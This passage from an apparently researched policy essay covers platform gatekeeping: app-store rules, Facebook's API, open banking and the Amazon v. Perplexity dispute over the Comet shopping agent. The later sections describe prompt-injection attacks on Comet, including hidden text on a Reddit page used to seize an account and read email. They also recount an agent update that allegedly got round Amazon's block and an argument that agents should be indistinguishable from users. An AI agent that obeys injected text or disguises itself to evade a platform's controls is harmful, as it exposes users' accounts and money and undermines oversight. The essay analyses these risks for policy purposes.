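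The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It objected to how Apple's tracking prompt worked, not to the aim of protecting privacy. The prompt did not give users enough information for valid consent under European privacy law, so publishers had to show a second window. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. Apple needed only one window for its own advertising, and at first had shown none. Italy's competition authority fined Apple about €98.6 million in December 2025, also because of the double request. In its view, Apple could have protected users just as well by letting developers obtain consent in a single step.

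Apple said it would appeal the Italian decision. In France, *Le Figaro* and *L'Équipe* were claiming €70 million from the company after the fine (Godard, 2026).

Germany's authority settled its own investigation without a fine in August 2026, after Apple promised to revise the prompt and apply the same rules to its own services, a change that will cover nearly all of the European Union (Belfiore, 2026, *En Europe, Apple va revoir son anti tracker pour iOS*). The word "tracking" will disappear from outside apps' prompts, which will look like Apple's own (Lellouche, 2026, *iPhone : Apple modifie l'App Tracking Transparency (ATT) en Europe*). Apple planned the new version for iOS 27.2 and made it mandatory in five countries. The new version also lets an app ask again after a year (Belfiore, 2026, *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps*).

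Equal treatment through a milder prompt may lead more people to accept tracking. That would benefit outside advertisers but reduce some users' privacy. A regulator could avoid this by requiring Apple to make its own prompt as blunt as everyone else's, which would be just as neutral between companies.

### Forced opening

The Open App Markets Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies such as Apple and Google to let users install apps and app stores from other sources, and to give outside developers equal access to the phone's functions. Daniel Francis argued against it in detail before a Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Daniel Francis*, 2023). Francis is a law professor at New York University and a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law.

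He mainly argues that a platform forced to admit other stores can no longer keep out malicious apps and disreputable developers. He cites the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the National Security Agency and several other bodies, nearly all of which advise people to use official stores. He sees no "serious room for doubt" that more outside stores would put consumers at greater risk.

Another argument is that a legal defense for security measures does not help much in doubtful cases if the platform has to prove it after years of litigation. Francis imagines an app called "USA Trusty Maps" that Russian hackers secretly control. A platform that suspects this but can't prove it might let the app in to avoid a lawsuit. He also expects platforms to build fewer new features if they have to share each one with every developer.

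The official advice is sound for someone choosing where to download an app today. It is weaker evidence about a law requiring phones to allow outside app stores, because the advice concerns stores that mostly operated without any check by the phone's maker, and such a law can keep that check.

The European Union did this through the Digital Markets Act, under which Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones there since March 2024. Apple still notarizes every app those stores offer, using automated scans and a human check for security, privacy and whether the app does what it promises. Japan's law took full effect in December 2025. Apple opened iPhones there to other stores and kept notarization, but it did not allow installs directly from websites, the route with the highest share of unwanted files in the Android study.

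So Francis's prediction that platforms would lose control over incoming apps did not come true in these places, though it might under a law with a narrower security exception. He was more accurate about broad security. In February 2025 an alternative store began offering European iPhone users a pornography app, which Apple had never allowed in its own store. Apple objected publicly, but the app had passed notarization, which does not cover taste. His warning about features also has some support. Apple has withheld iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, from European users and blames the law's sharing duties. But Apple also benefits if the law appears to have drawbacks, so its decision is not clear evidence that the law was the cause.

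It is harder to say whether malware increased. A proper test would compare infections on European iPhones before and after March 2024 with infections elsewhere, and no such comparison appears to be public. Few people use the new stores, so even a large difference in risk would barely affect the total number of infections.

Apple's terms are one reason few people use alternative app stores. It charged developers €0.50 for each yearly install above one million, even for apps from other stores, so a free app with three million users could owe €1 million a year. The software company MacPaw closed its alternative store in February 2026 and blamed complicated business terms. In July Apple lost a legal challenge over the EU's rules (Euronews, *UE : Apple perd son recours contre les règles de concurrence*, 2026). The next month Apple said it had reached a compromise with the European Commission.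 *L'App Store change en Europe* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Apple will drop the fee per install and make other payment methods easier to use, but will keep charging a commission. If more people now use the alternative stores, the stores' effect on security should become easier to measure.

### From apps to agents

Several lessons from app stores apply to agents. A platform can require an agent's maker to identify itself and can cut the agent off if it misbehaves, as Apple can revoke a developer's certificate. Checking an agent is separate from selling or running it, so a platform can require a check without reserving access for its own product. Reviewers could catch an agent that requests far more access than it needs for its purpose. As with the tracking prompt, regulators can ask whether outside agents face warnings and confirmations that the platform's own agent does not.

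The sandbox carries over less well to agents. It protects users by isolating apps from one another, but an agent is useful because it works across them. An agent that reads an email, finds a date and books a table has to carry information from one app to another. The platform can still restrict the agent, as Google does with Gemini, but isolating it completely would make it useless.

Inspection before release also reveals much less about an agent than about an ordinary app. An ordinary app's code largely determines what it can do, although some apps download new instructions later. Because an agent's behavior depends on what it reads, it may order groceries correctly a thousand times and then follow the instructions in a prompt injection. The developer can also replace the underlying model on its servers without changing the app on the phone.

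Testing can only loosely bound this risk. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it resists all *n* attacks in a test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so resisting 3,000 attacks would be good evidence of a failure rate below 0.1%. That could still let up to 1,000 in a million similar attacks succeed. Real attackers also look for texts that the testers did not try, so the failure rate in real use could be higher.

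A one-time approval modeled on app review would therefore give users too much confidence in an agent. Repeated tests, limits on what the agent may do and records of what it did would have to provide more of the protection.

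## Data interfaces: Facebook's closed API and open banking

An app store lets a platform control which software reaches a phone, while an API lets it control what that software can learn about a customer or do with her account, even after she has agreed. Facebook opened its API to almost anyone and later closed much of it. European law required banks to open interfaces to firms that many banks had tried to keep out.

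### What Facebook's API gave away

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a much later complaint that open access attracted developers and users and helped produce Facebook's large advertising profits.

A person who logged in to an app through Facebook saw a list of the data the app requested and agreed to share it. Until 2014 the list could include her friends' data, such as birthdays, home towns, photos and pages they had liked. The friends never saw the request and could prevent the sharing only through a separate setting that few people changed.

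Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this feature in 2014. His app offered a personality test, and his company paid people a small sum to take it. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million people. Kogan's company compared test takers' results with their Facebook likes and used the pattern to predict their friends' personalities. It then passed data on American voters to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The transfer broke Facebook's rules, but Facebook had no technical way to enforce them once the data had left its servers. The app had collected the data without a break-in, by using the API as Facebook designed it.

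Facebook announced that it would close the API before this scandal, though people often assume the scandal was the reason. In April 2014 Facebook said that apps would lose access to data about friends who did not use the same app, and that it would review any app that requested more than basic information. It said people were often surprised to learn that a friend had shared their data. New apps had to follow the rules at once, while existing apps had until the end of April 2015. Kogan's company signed its contract with an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica in June 2014. Facebook had already refused his request for wider permissions under the new rules, but his app kept its old access during the grace period. The press first reported the transfer in December 2015, and it became a worldwide scandal in 2018.

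The new rule therefore addressed a serious danger, and it would have prevented most of the data harvesting if Facebook had applied it to existing apps immediately.

### Competitors and favored partners

Facebook also had a competitive reason to limit access. In January 2013 Twitter released Vine, an app for six-second videos that let new users find their Facebook friends. API Evangelist's *APIs are at the Center of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Lawsuit* (2020) reproduces part of the FTC's complaint, which quotes an email that a Facebook director wrote on the day of Vine's release. He proposed to cut off Vine's access to the friends API unless anyone objected, and said a response for the press was ready. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, answered, "[Y]up, go for it."

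The FTC alleged that this was part of a policy under which Facebook allowed apps to use important APIs only if they did not develop competing functions and did not connect with or promote other social networks. Such a condition does not protect privacy. It would have excluded a competitor that handled data carefully, while letting in Kogan's personality test, which did not compete with Facebook.

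More internal documents became public through a lawsuit by the developer Six4Three, whose app searched friends' photos for pictures of them in swimwear. Six4Three's *Plaintiffs Fifth Amended Complaint for Injunction and Damages* alleges that Zuckerberg decided in 2012 to shut down many developers' businesses by restricting the data they depended on. This is the plaintiff's account, and its own app was the kind that a privacy rule should stop. But a UK parliamentary committee published about 250 pages of the documents in December 2018, and some of them support the commercial explanation. In a 2012 email, Zuckerberg wrote that sharing through outside apps "may be good for the world but it's not good for us" unless the content also came back to Facebook. He also doubted that leaks between developers had caused the company a real problem.

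The documents also showed that Facebook had made exceptions for certain companies, including Airbnb, Netflix and Lyft. Facebook replied that Six4Three had selected the documents to mislead, and that the exceptions gave access to lists of friends but not to the friends' private information. Even so, privacy alone does not explain why commercial partners could get a list of friends after 2015 when Vine had lost its own access in 2013.

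Techdirt's *Open Season*, a commentary on the antitrust suits, argues that the API claims are stronger than those about Facebook's acquisitions, but that the suits leave out the privacy concerns that may have led Facebook to close access. The privacy and competition explanations are compatible, because ending access to friends' data protected people from thousands of apps and also left Facebook as the only company with the full map of who knew whom. Facebook could have protected privacy without cutting off Vine, for example by offering a narrower function that told Vine only which of a user's friends already had a Vine account.

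### How the courts disposed of the claims

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020. In June 2021, in *FTC v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), a U.S. District Court judge dismissed the complaint but let the FTC refile. He found that a policy of refusing API access to competitors is not unlawful in general. He wrote that Facebook might have broken the law in how it treated particular apps, but those decisions dated from 2013, which was too long ago for the FTC to get an injunction over them.

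In an amended complaint in August 2021, the FTC argued that the restrictions had crushed developers such as Circle and Path and deprived users of services that might have forced Facebook to improve. In January 2022 the judge let the claims about acquisitions proceed but again excluded those about the API, because Facebook had abandoned the policy in 2018. An appeals court rejected similar claims by a group of states in 2023. After a trial on the acquisitions, the judge ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not proved that Meta, formerly Facebook, held a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

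No court ever decided whether privacy justified the closure. The FTC lost because companies are generally free to refuse to deal with competitors and because the events were too old, so the outcome is poor evidence that Facebook's reasons were honest. The case also shows that such a lawsuit is of little use to a developer, since Twitter had shut Vine down years before the FTC sued.

### Bank passwords

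Budgeting apps need to know what their users spend, but for years most banks offered no API for this data, so the apps asked customers for their bank passwords. A data aggregator, a company that connects apps with many banks, then logged in as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the bank's web pages. This practice is called screen scraping, an older technique related to screen automation.

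The method gives a budgeting app far more access than it needs. An app that only has to read a balance receives a password that may also open the customer's other accounts or help a thief move money. The aggregator has to store the password, which makes its database an attractive target. A customer who wants to stop one app has to change her password, which cuts off every other app that uses it. The bank may also be unable to tell whether an aggregator or a thief is logging in.

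Banks therefore had good grounds to object, but they also had an interest in keeping customers on their own websites. In late 2015 several large American banks temporarily cut off or slowed the aggregators' access. German banks went further, and their standard terms forbade customers to enter their online banking codes on outside payment services. This mainly hurt Sofort, which competed with the banks' own payment service, Giropay. Germany's competition authority declared the terms unlawful in 2016. It accepted that banks may protect online banking, but found that these rules were not a necessary part of any consistent security concept.

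### How licensed access works

The European Union replaced this standoff with a requirement that banks give outside firms access. Its second Payment Services Directive took effect in January 2018, and the technical rules followed in September 2019. The UK adopted the same rules and kept them after leaving the Union. Its competition authority had also ordered the nine largest banks to build a common API, which saved outside firms from connecting to each bank differently.

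A firm that wants access first applies to a national financial regulator. It has to describe its security measures and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. Once licensed, it can get a digital certificate that identifies it to every bank. Banks may not require a contract for access, which in practice prevents them from charging for the basic service.

When a customer connects an outside firm's app to her bank account, the app usually sends her to the bank's website or app to log in. The bank then gives the firm a digital token that works only for the service she agreed to, and the firm never sees her password. She can end the connection without affecting any other app.

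The login requires strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity from different categories: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), or something she is (such as her fingerprint). For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to the exact amount and recipient, and it becomes void if either changes.

EU rules at first allowed banks to require a new login every 90 days before an outside firm could keep reading a customer's data, and the EU lengthened this to 180 days in 2023. The UK instead lets the outside firm ask the customer every 90 days whether she still agrees. Under the technical rules, a firm may collect data at most four times a day when the customer is not using the app, unless the bank agrees to more.

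A bank can still refuse a licensed firm if it has objective evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access, but it must report the refusal to the regulator. This partly answers Francis's worry that a platform would have to admit a suspicious app or face years in court, because the bank can act at once and the regulator can check its reason soon afterward.

### Adoption, fraud and poor interfaces

Open Banking Limited, which runs the UK's common standard, counted about 15 million active users in July 2025, up from one million in early 2020. Many people clearly want such services when they work, though the count doesn't measure how safe they are.

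The evidence on fraud mostly concerns authentication. In a 2024 report, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that the fraud rate on card payments was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not apply. Cross-border payments are probably riskier anyway, so the whole difference can't be attributed to authentication. The card payment data also don't show whether licensed apps are safer than shared passwords. The main argument that they are safer is that a thief who steals a limited token gets less access than one who steals a password.

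Reliability has been the main complaint. A bank that must provide an interface for its competitors has little reason to make it work well. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority (EBA) listed practices that obstructed outside firms. Some banks made customers authenticate twice for a payment when once was enough, asked them to reconfirm consent they had already given, or made them type their account numbers by hand. Each step could look like a precaution, but it also gave customers another chance to give up. In February 2021, more than three years after the directive took effect, the EBA called on national authorities to act, because these obstacles broke the law and banks had to remove them.

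The problem persisted, so the European Union wrote new rules. Matheson's *PSD3 and PSR Published* lists the uneven performance of open banking among the weaknesses that the reform addresses. According to PwC Legal's *EU’s New Payments Framework* (2026), banks will have to provide dedicated interfaces with the same data that customers can see, and a dashboard where customers manage their consents. The rules also include a deliberately non-exhaustive list of prohibited obstacles, so that banks can't escape it by inventing new ones. A European Parliament committee approved the agreement on the reform in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The main rules won't apply until 21 months after they enter into force.

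### The American dispute

In the United States, open banking grew without such a law. By 2024, at least 100 million consumers had authorized outside firms to access their financial data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their data under rules set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), but the bureau did not complete those rules until October 2024. They required banks with at least $850 million in assets to share 24 months of a customer's transactions, free of charge, with firms the customer authorized. Those firms could use the data only as reasonably needed to provide the service the customer requested.

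Banking groups sued the same day, and the bureau's new leadership soon agreed that the rule was unlawful. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing it. PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite* reports that the judge read section 1033 as granting access to the consumer or to an agent with duties like a trustee's, but not to commercial third parties. If that reading prevails, a customer's authorization alone would not entitle the maker of an AI agent to access under the law.

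An appeals court paused the case in March 2026 while the bureau wrote a replacement rule, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB’s open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) says that by June the bureau reportedly intended to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. The bureau sent a proposal to the White House for review that summer, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (August 2026), but it appears not to have published the text by early December. The 2024 rule remains on the books, and state officials might still try to enforce it. Two bills in New York would create a similar right under state law, also without fees.

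In July 2025, without waiting for the rule, JPMorgan Chase told aggregators that they would have to pay for data they had typically received free. The fees under discussion varied with how a firm used the data, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*. In November, Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025) reported agreements with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya. The agreements cover more than 95% of the data requests on the bank's systems, according to The MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025), which quotes a bank spokesman as saying that the deals would make open banking "safer and more sustainable".

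The bank had some evidence that aggregators' requests were a burden. In an internal memo reported by CNBC, it counted 1.89 billion of them in June 2025, only 13% of which were initiated by customers. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, argues that free access gives outside firms no reason to request only what they need, according to Orrick's *The CFPB’s PFDR Rule Revisited* (2025). A small charge per request would correct that, as would a limit like Europe's four unattended requests a day, which would cost a careful firm nothing.

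JPMorgan reportedly wanted the highest fees from payment companies, although a charge for server load should be the same for a budgeting app and a payment app that make equally many requests. The Congressional Research Service suggests a commercial motive, because payments made directly from a bank account replace card payments, on which banks earn fees. Security may be another motive. The same memo stated that transfers initiated through aggregators were 69% more likely to lead to fraud claims, and a bank often has to refund a customer for an unauthorized transfer. If fraud explains the higher fee, an aggregator with a good fraud record should pay less. The contracts are not public, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

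Financial technology firms and consumer advocates answer that fees will keep new firms out of the market, according to Goodwin's *Nearly 14,000 Voices Weigh In* (2025), a review of comments to the bureau. The firms that reached deals with JPMorgan were established aggregators, which can spread a fee over many customers.

Password sharing has also survived. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reports that large banks are moving to API partnerships without a federal rule, but in June 2026 Consumer Finance Monitor still described scraping with passwords as prevalent. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would require aggregators to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, and would bar banks from blocking it for customers who do not opt out. Customers could then still share their data when a bank's API is bad or expensive,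 but the least safe method would stay in use.

### Which features made access safer

The arrangements differ in who admits a firm, what the firm receives and who pays when something goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who admits the firm | What it can reach | Who bears losses | Quality of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's API before 2014 | Facebook, with little review | User's data and friends' data | Mostly the people exposed | Facebook could withdraw it at will |
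| Shared bank password | Nobody | Potentially everything the customer can | Often disputed | Same as the customer's, until blocked |
| EU and UK open banking | Public regulator | Accounts and services the customer approved | Bank refunds first, then recovers from a firm at fault | Must match the customer's own online access |
| US contracts | The bank | Set by contract | Set by contract | Set by contract |

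When a public body licenses firms, it can judge whether a firm is fit to hold data without considering whether it competes with the bank. Facebook judged both itself, which is how Vine could lose access while Kogan's app kept it. But licensing mostly assesses the firm, and an honest, insured company can still run an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

Under the European rules, the bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, even if an outside firm initiated it, so the customer does not have to work out which company failed. If the outside firm was at fault, it must then compensate the bank, which gives it a reason to be careful. A bank that has to admit outside firms and also pay for their mistakes will look for reasons to keep them out. The American rule of 2024 left liability to existing law, and this gave the banks their best argument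 against the rule.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Tying each approval to an amount and recipient would be especially useful with agents, because a hijacked agent could not redirect the money without the customer seeing a different name or sum. But the agent could still pay the right shop the right amount and send the groceries to a stranger's address, so the shop would have to include the address in what the customer approves.

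Equal service is the hardest feature to enforce, as the long dispute over obstacles shows. European banks must offer outside firms an interface that performs as well as the one their customers use. That standard could be too low for agents, because a platform might give outside agents everything a person can see and tap while its own agent uses a faster private channel with more data. Anyone writing an access rule for agents, whether for workplace data such as Slack's or for the certification of phone assistants, has to decide whether outside agents should get service equal to what customers get or to what the platform's own agent gets.

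## Amazon v. Perplexity: may a shop refuse a customer's agent?

European banks must give access to the licensed firms their customers choose, but American online shops have no such duty. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, to keep out the shopping assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The suit was Amazon's first against an AI company over autonomous shopping agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Customers had let the assistant use their accounts, but Amazon had forbidden it. The appeals court decided a narrower question than whose permission counts, which the case had seemed likely to settle.

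### How Comet shops in a customer's account

Comet runs on the user's computer and is built on Chromium, the free software underlying Google's Chrome. It works like any other browser until the user gives its agent, the Assistant, a task. Suppose a user who is signed in to Amazon asks the Assistant for a pack of batteries. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. An AI model there works out the next step, such as typing in the search box, and sends back an instruction. The browser carries it out, Amazon returns a new page, and this repeats until the batteries are in the cart or ordered.

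Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon in this process. Amazon receives requests from the customer's computer, with the cookie that shows she has logged in. Each request also carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, and Comet sent the same string as Chrome. Nothing in the requests explicitly identified software as choosing the clicks, but Amazon could look for subtler signs, and it had detected the Assistant by early August 2025.

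Copying Chrome's user-agent string is common. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that many websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognize, so new browsers imitate established ones. Vivaldi does this, and so does Brave much of the time. Even Chrome's string contains the words "Mozilla" and "Safari". This explains why Comet looked like Chrome, but Amazon wanted a separate signal that the Assistant was at work.

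### Amazon's complaint

In late 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' Amazon orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns hard for customers. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. After Amazon found Comet there the next summer, it asked Perplexity to identify the Assistant. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string to do so.

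Kaba sent his letter on 31 October 2025, and Amazon sued four days later. Amazon's main complaint was that Perplexity hid the agent. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and Kaba argued that unless they do, a shop can't monitor them, restrict harmful conduct or discuss problems with their makers.

Amazon had solid grounds for its security complaint. Kaba cited a report on "CometJacking", in which a single click let an attacker use the Assistant to steal data, and a test in which Comet followed an obvious phishing email to a malicious site and asked the user for her bank login. *Educated Guesswork* describes another attack, which Brave, a competing browser maker, demonstrated. A user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page that contained a prompt injection, and the attacker took over her Perplexity account and obtained email from her Gmail. An attacker with similar control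 over a shopping session could order goods to another address or post fake reviews. Kaba added that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

*Educated Guesswork* accepts that these attacks are real but doubts that they explain the lawsuit. Ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage, and Amazon does not sue browser makers over them. Thieves also have easier methods, such as credit card fraud. But the post concedes that prompt injection could become worth using against Amazon's customers if it took little money or effort. Some of the malicious text could be in Amazon's own product listings, where Amazon could find and remove it more easily than Perplexity could.

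Amazon also objected that Comet made shopping worse because the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery method and did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. These objections concern the quality of service, and a customer who dislikes the result can stop using the Assistant.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law. The federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. A company can sue under it if the violation costs the company at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon counted the hours its employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet toward that minimum.

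### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity answered that the Assistant belongs to the user and acts with her rights. It wrote in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity also said Comet stores login details only on the user's device. Storing them there lowers the risk of mass password theft from Perplexity's servers, but it does not protect a customer whose Assistant follows a malicious instruction while she is logged in, because the attacker then doesn't need her password. Perplexity's servers also receive screenshots, which may show her orders or address.

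PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which work with the consent of the restaurants and airlines they serve. The comparison fits "Buy with Pro" well, because Perplexity stood between the shop and the buyer as a delivery app does. It fits Comet less well, because the customer orders from Amazon in her own name and through her own account.

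Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. Sellers pay for many of the top positions in an Amazon search, and an agent can ignore those listings. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, so it has a large margin to lose, as in the earlier worked example. With that much money at stake, Amazon's security reason should be examined closely, but a demonstrated attack on Comet is real whatever Amazon's motive.

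### The March injunction

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out until the case was decided. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026, after calling the question close. She relied on a 2016 appeals court decision about Power Ventures, a company that collected people's contacts from several social networks on one page. Facebook users had allowed Power to use their accounts, but Facebook had told it to stop. The appeals court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their login details with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

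On that principle, Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the law. She barred it from using agents to enter Amazon's password-protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The courts suspended the order while Perplexity appealed.

### The appeals court on who "accesses" the shop

At the hearing in June 2026, the judges wondered whether the user or Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers. One suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key and said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", as Stockopedia reported.

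The court set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous panel that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. His argument ran as follows:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who does the accessing.
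2. To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's own servers never communicate with Amazon's.
3. Perplexity could still have entered by using the Assistant as its tool. On the evidence so far, however, the user enters, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entry by Perplexity.
4. Because this is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve real ambiguity in favor of the accused. Amazon's reading could also have made its own customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

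Smith took the description of how Comet works from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others. He distinguished the Power Ventures decision partly because that court had assumed access without discussing it. He also declined to rely fully on a case that favored Perplexity, because it concerned a browser extension that only recorded what Facebook sent to its users, whereas the Assistant also takes actions.

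The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is also the easiest to dispute. Amazon's lawyer had argued that the user could not be acting alone, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. *Educated Guesswork* replies that the shopping need not depend on that connection, because Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's computer. The post also gives an example that favors Amazon. A browser maker could use a customer's computer to send its own commands, unrelated to anything she had asked for. Most engineers would then say that the maker was visiting the site, even though the traffic came from her machine.

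Both examples suggest that responsibility should depend more on who decides what the agent does than on which computer sends the request. Smith allowed for this by saying that the result might change if Perplexity had more control. But Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) draws a simpler lesson from his reasoning, advising makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. An agent whose browser runs on its maker's servers would therefore carry more legal risk than Comet.

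That has little to do with safety. A browser on a remote server can hold only the shopping login, while one on the user's computer may also be signed in to her email and bank. If makers choose to run the browser on the user's computer for legal reasons, a prompt injection could do more harm.

### Consumer choice and the security evidence

To get a preliminary injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer harm that later compensation could not repair. Smith found its evidence weak. He considered the damage to the shopping experience abstract, and found it unclear how far users would blame the Assistant for that damage, since they had chosen to use it.

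Amazon cited several researchers who had found security risks in Comet. Perplexity replied that it had dealt with those risks and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Smith did not decide which side was right. He noted that only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. He concluded that the declaration gave "some support" to Amazon's concern, but that the evidence was limited and Perplexity's improvements partly offset it.

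The court found that Amazon had not shown enough danger to its own store to justify an emergency order, but it did not find that Comet was safe. A weakness demonstrated on Reddit still matters to a shop, since the same Assistant reads both sites. Amazon could have made a much stronger case by attacking the current version of Comet on a test account and recording how often it bought the wrong thing or sent an order to the attacker.

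In his reasoning about the public interest, Smith also wrote that blocking conduct that was probably legal would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". That reasoning does not give customers a right to use the agent of their choice.

### What the ruling left open

The court did not decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization or whether Amazon had lost enough money to sue. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not need to answer these questions once they found no access. Wilson Sonsini lists other claims Amazon might still bring, such as interference with its contracts, trespass on its computers and circumvention of technical protections.

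Smith added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. This shifts some of the risk to customers. If the customer is the one accessing the site, she may also be the one breaking its rules, and Amazon could close her account or sue her. HaystackID cites a prediction by Mike Masnick of Techdirt that platforms may go after users as the recording industry once did. Suing shoppers would be costly and unpopular, but the threat of losing an account with years of purchases and a Prime membership could deter many people from using outside agents.

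In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman describes the difficulty for lawmakers. If every site could enforce such terms, people might have to check for permission before doing ordinary things online. But Amazon had clearly told Perplexity to stay out, and site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman expects site owners to claim more power than they need.

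The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon may still try to detect and block the Assistant, and Perplexity may try to avoid detection, although the court did not say whether doing so is lawful. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the lawsuit continued before Judge Chesney. The same month, Amazon restricted Meta's agent, Muse, by technical means, which don't require winning a case first.

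### Should an agent have to identify itself?

There is a good case for making agents identify themselves, even if one distrusts Amazon's motives. A shop that knows an agent is shopping for a customer can ask her to confirm the purchase in a way the agent can't imitate, such as with a code sent to her phone. If researchers discover a flaw in one agent, the shop can suspend that agent without affecting anyone else. And if a customer says she never ordered a television, the shop has some chance of finding out what happened.

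Hidden agents also make it harder to catch thieves. Suppose software controls 21,000 sessions in a shop on a given day, 20,000 run by honest agents and 1,000 by thieves using stolen accounts. If a detector flagged every software-driven session, less than 5% of the flagged sessions would involve theft, and the shop would either annoy 20,000 customers or ignore the alarm. If the honest agents could prove who they were, the shop could focus on the remaining 1,000 sessions.

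This benefit depends on proof of identity. Any program can copy Comet's user-agent string, so a thief could pose as Comet. Reliable identification needs something harder to forge, such as a cryptographic signature on each request. Even a signature shows only who made the agent, not whether a prompt injection has taken it over.

The main objection is that agents are easier to exclude when they identify themselves. Smith observed that the signal Amazon wanted would also have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon had already told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the store, and it later asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet. The risk of being blocked gives every maker of agents a reason to disguise them.

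*Educated Guesswork* warns that the same logic could apply to other software. A site might forbid ad blockers in its terms, require browsers to disclose them, and then sue any browser maker that didn't comply. Browsers have traditionally let people change how a page looks, block trackers or use assistive technology without asking the site. An agent extends that freedom, but unlike an ad blocker, it can spend the user's money and follow instructions in text written by a stranger. Those risks are a reason to require disclosure from software that acts for the user, but not from software that only changes what she sees.

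Perplexity claims more than its argument needs when it says that an assistant must be indistinguishable from its user. An accountant can have full authority to deal with the tax office for a client and still sign as the client's accountant. Comet could likewise use all of a customer's permissions while identifying itself as an agent.

Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and to accept whatever it then decided about them. Perplexity wanted access without disclosure. A sensible arrangement would combine disclosure with access, as Zhang and Xu's certification proposal would. Neither company has much reason to concede first, so such an arrangement would probably have to come from a law or a common standard.

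### Amazon's own agents

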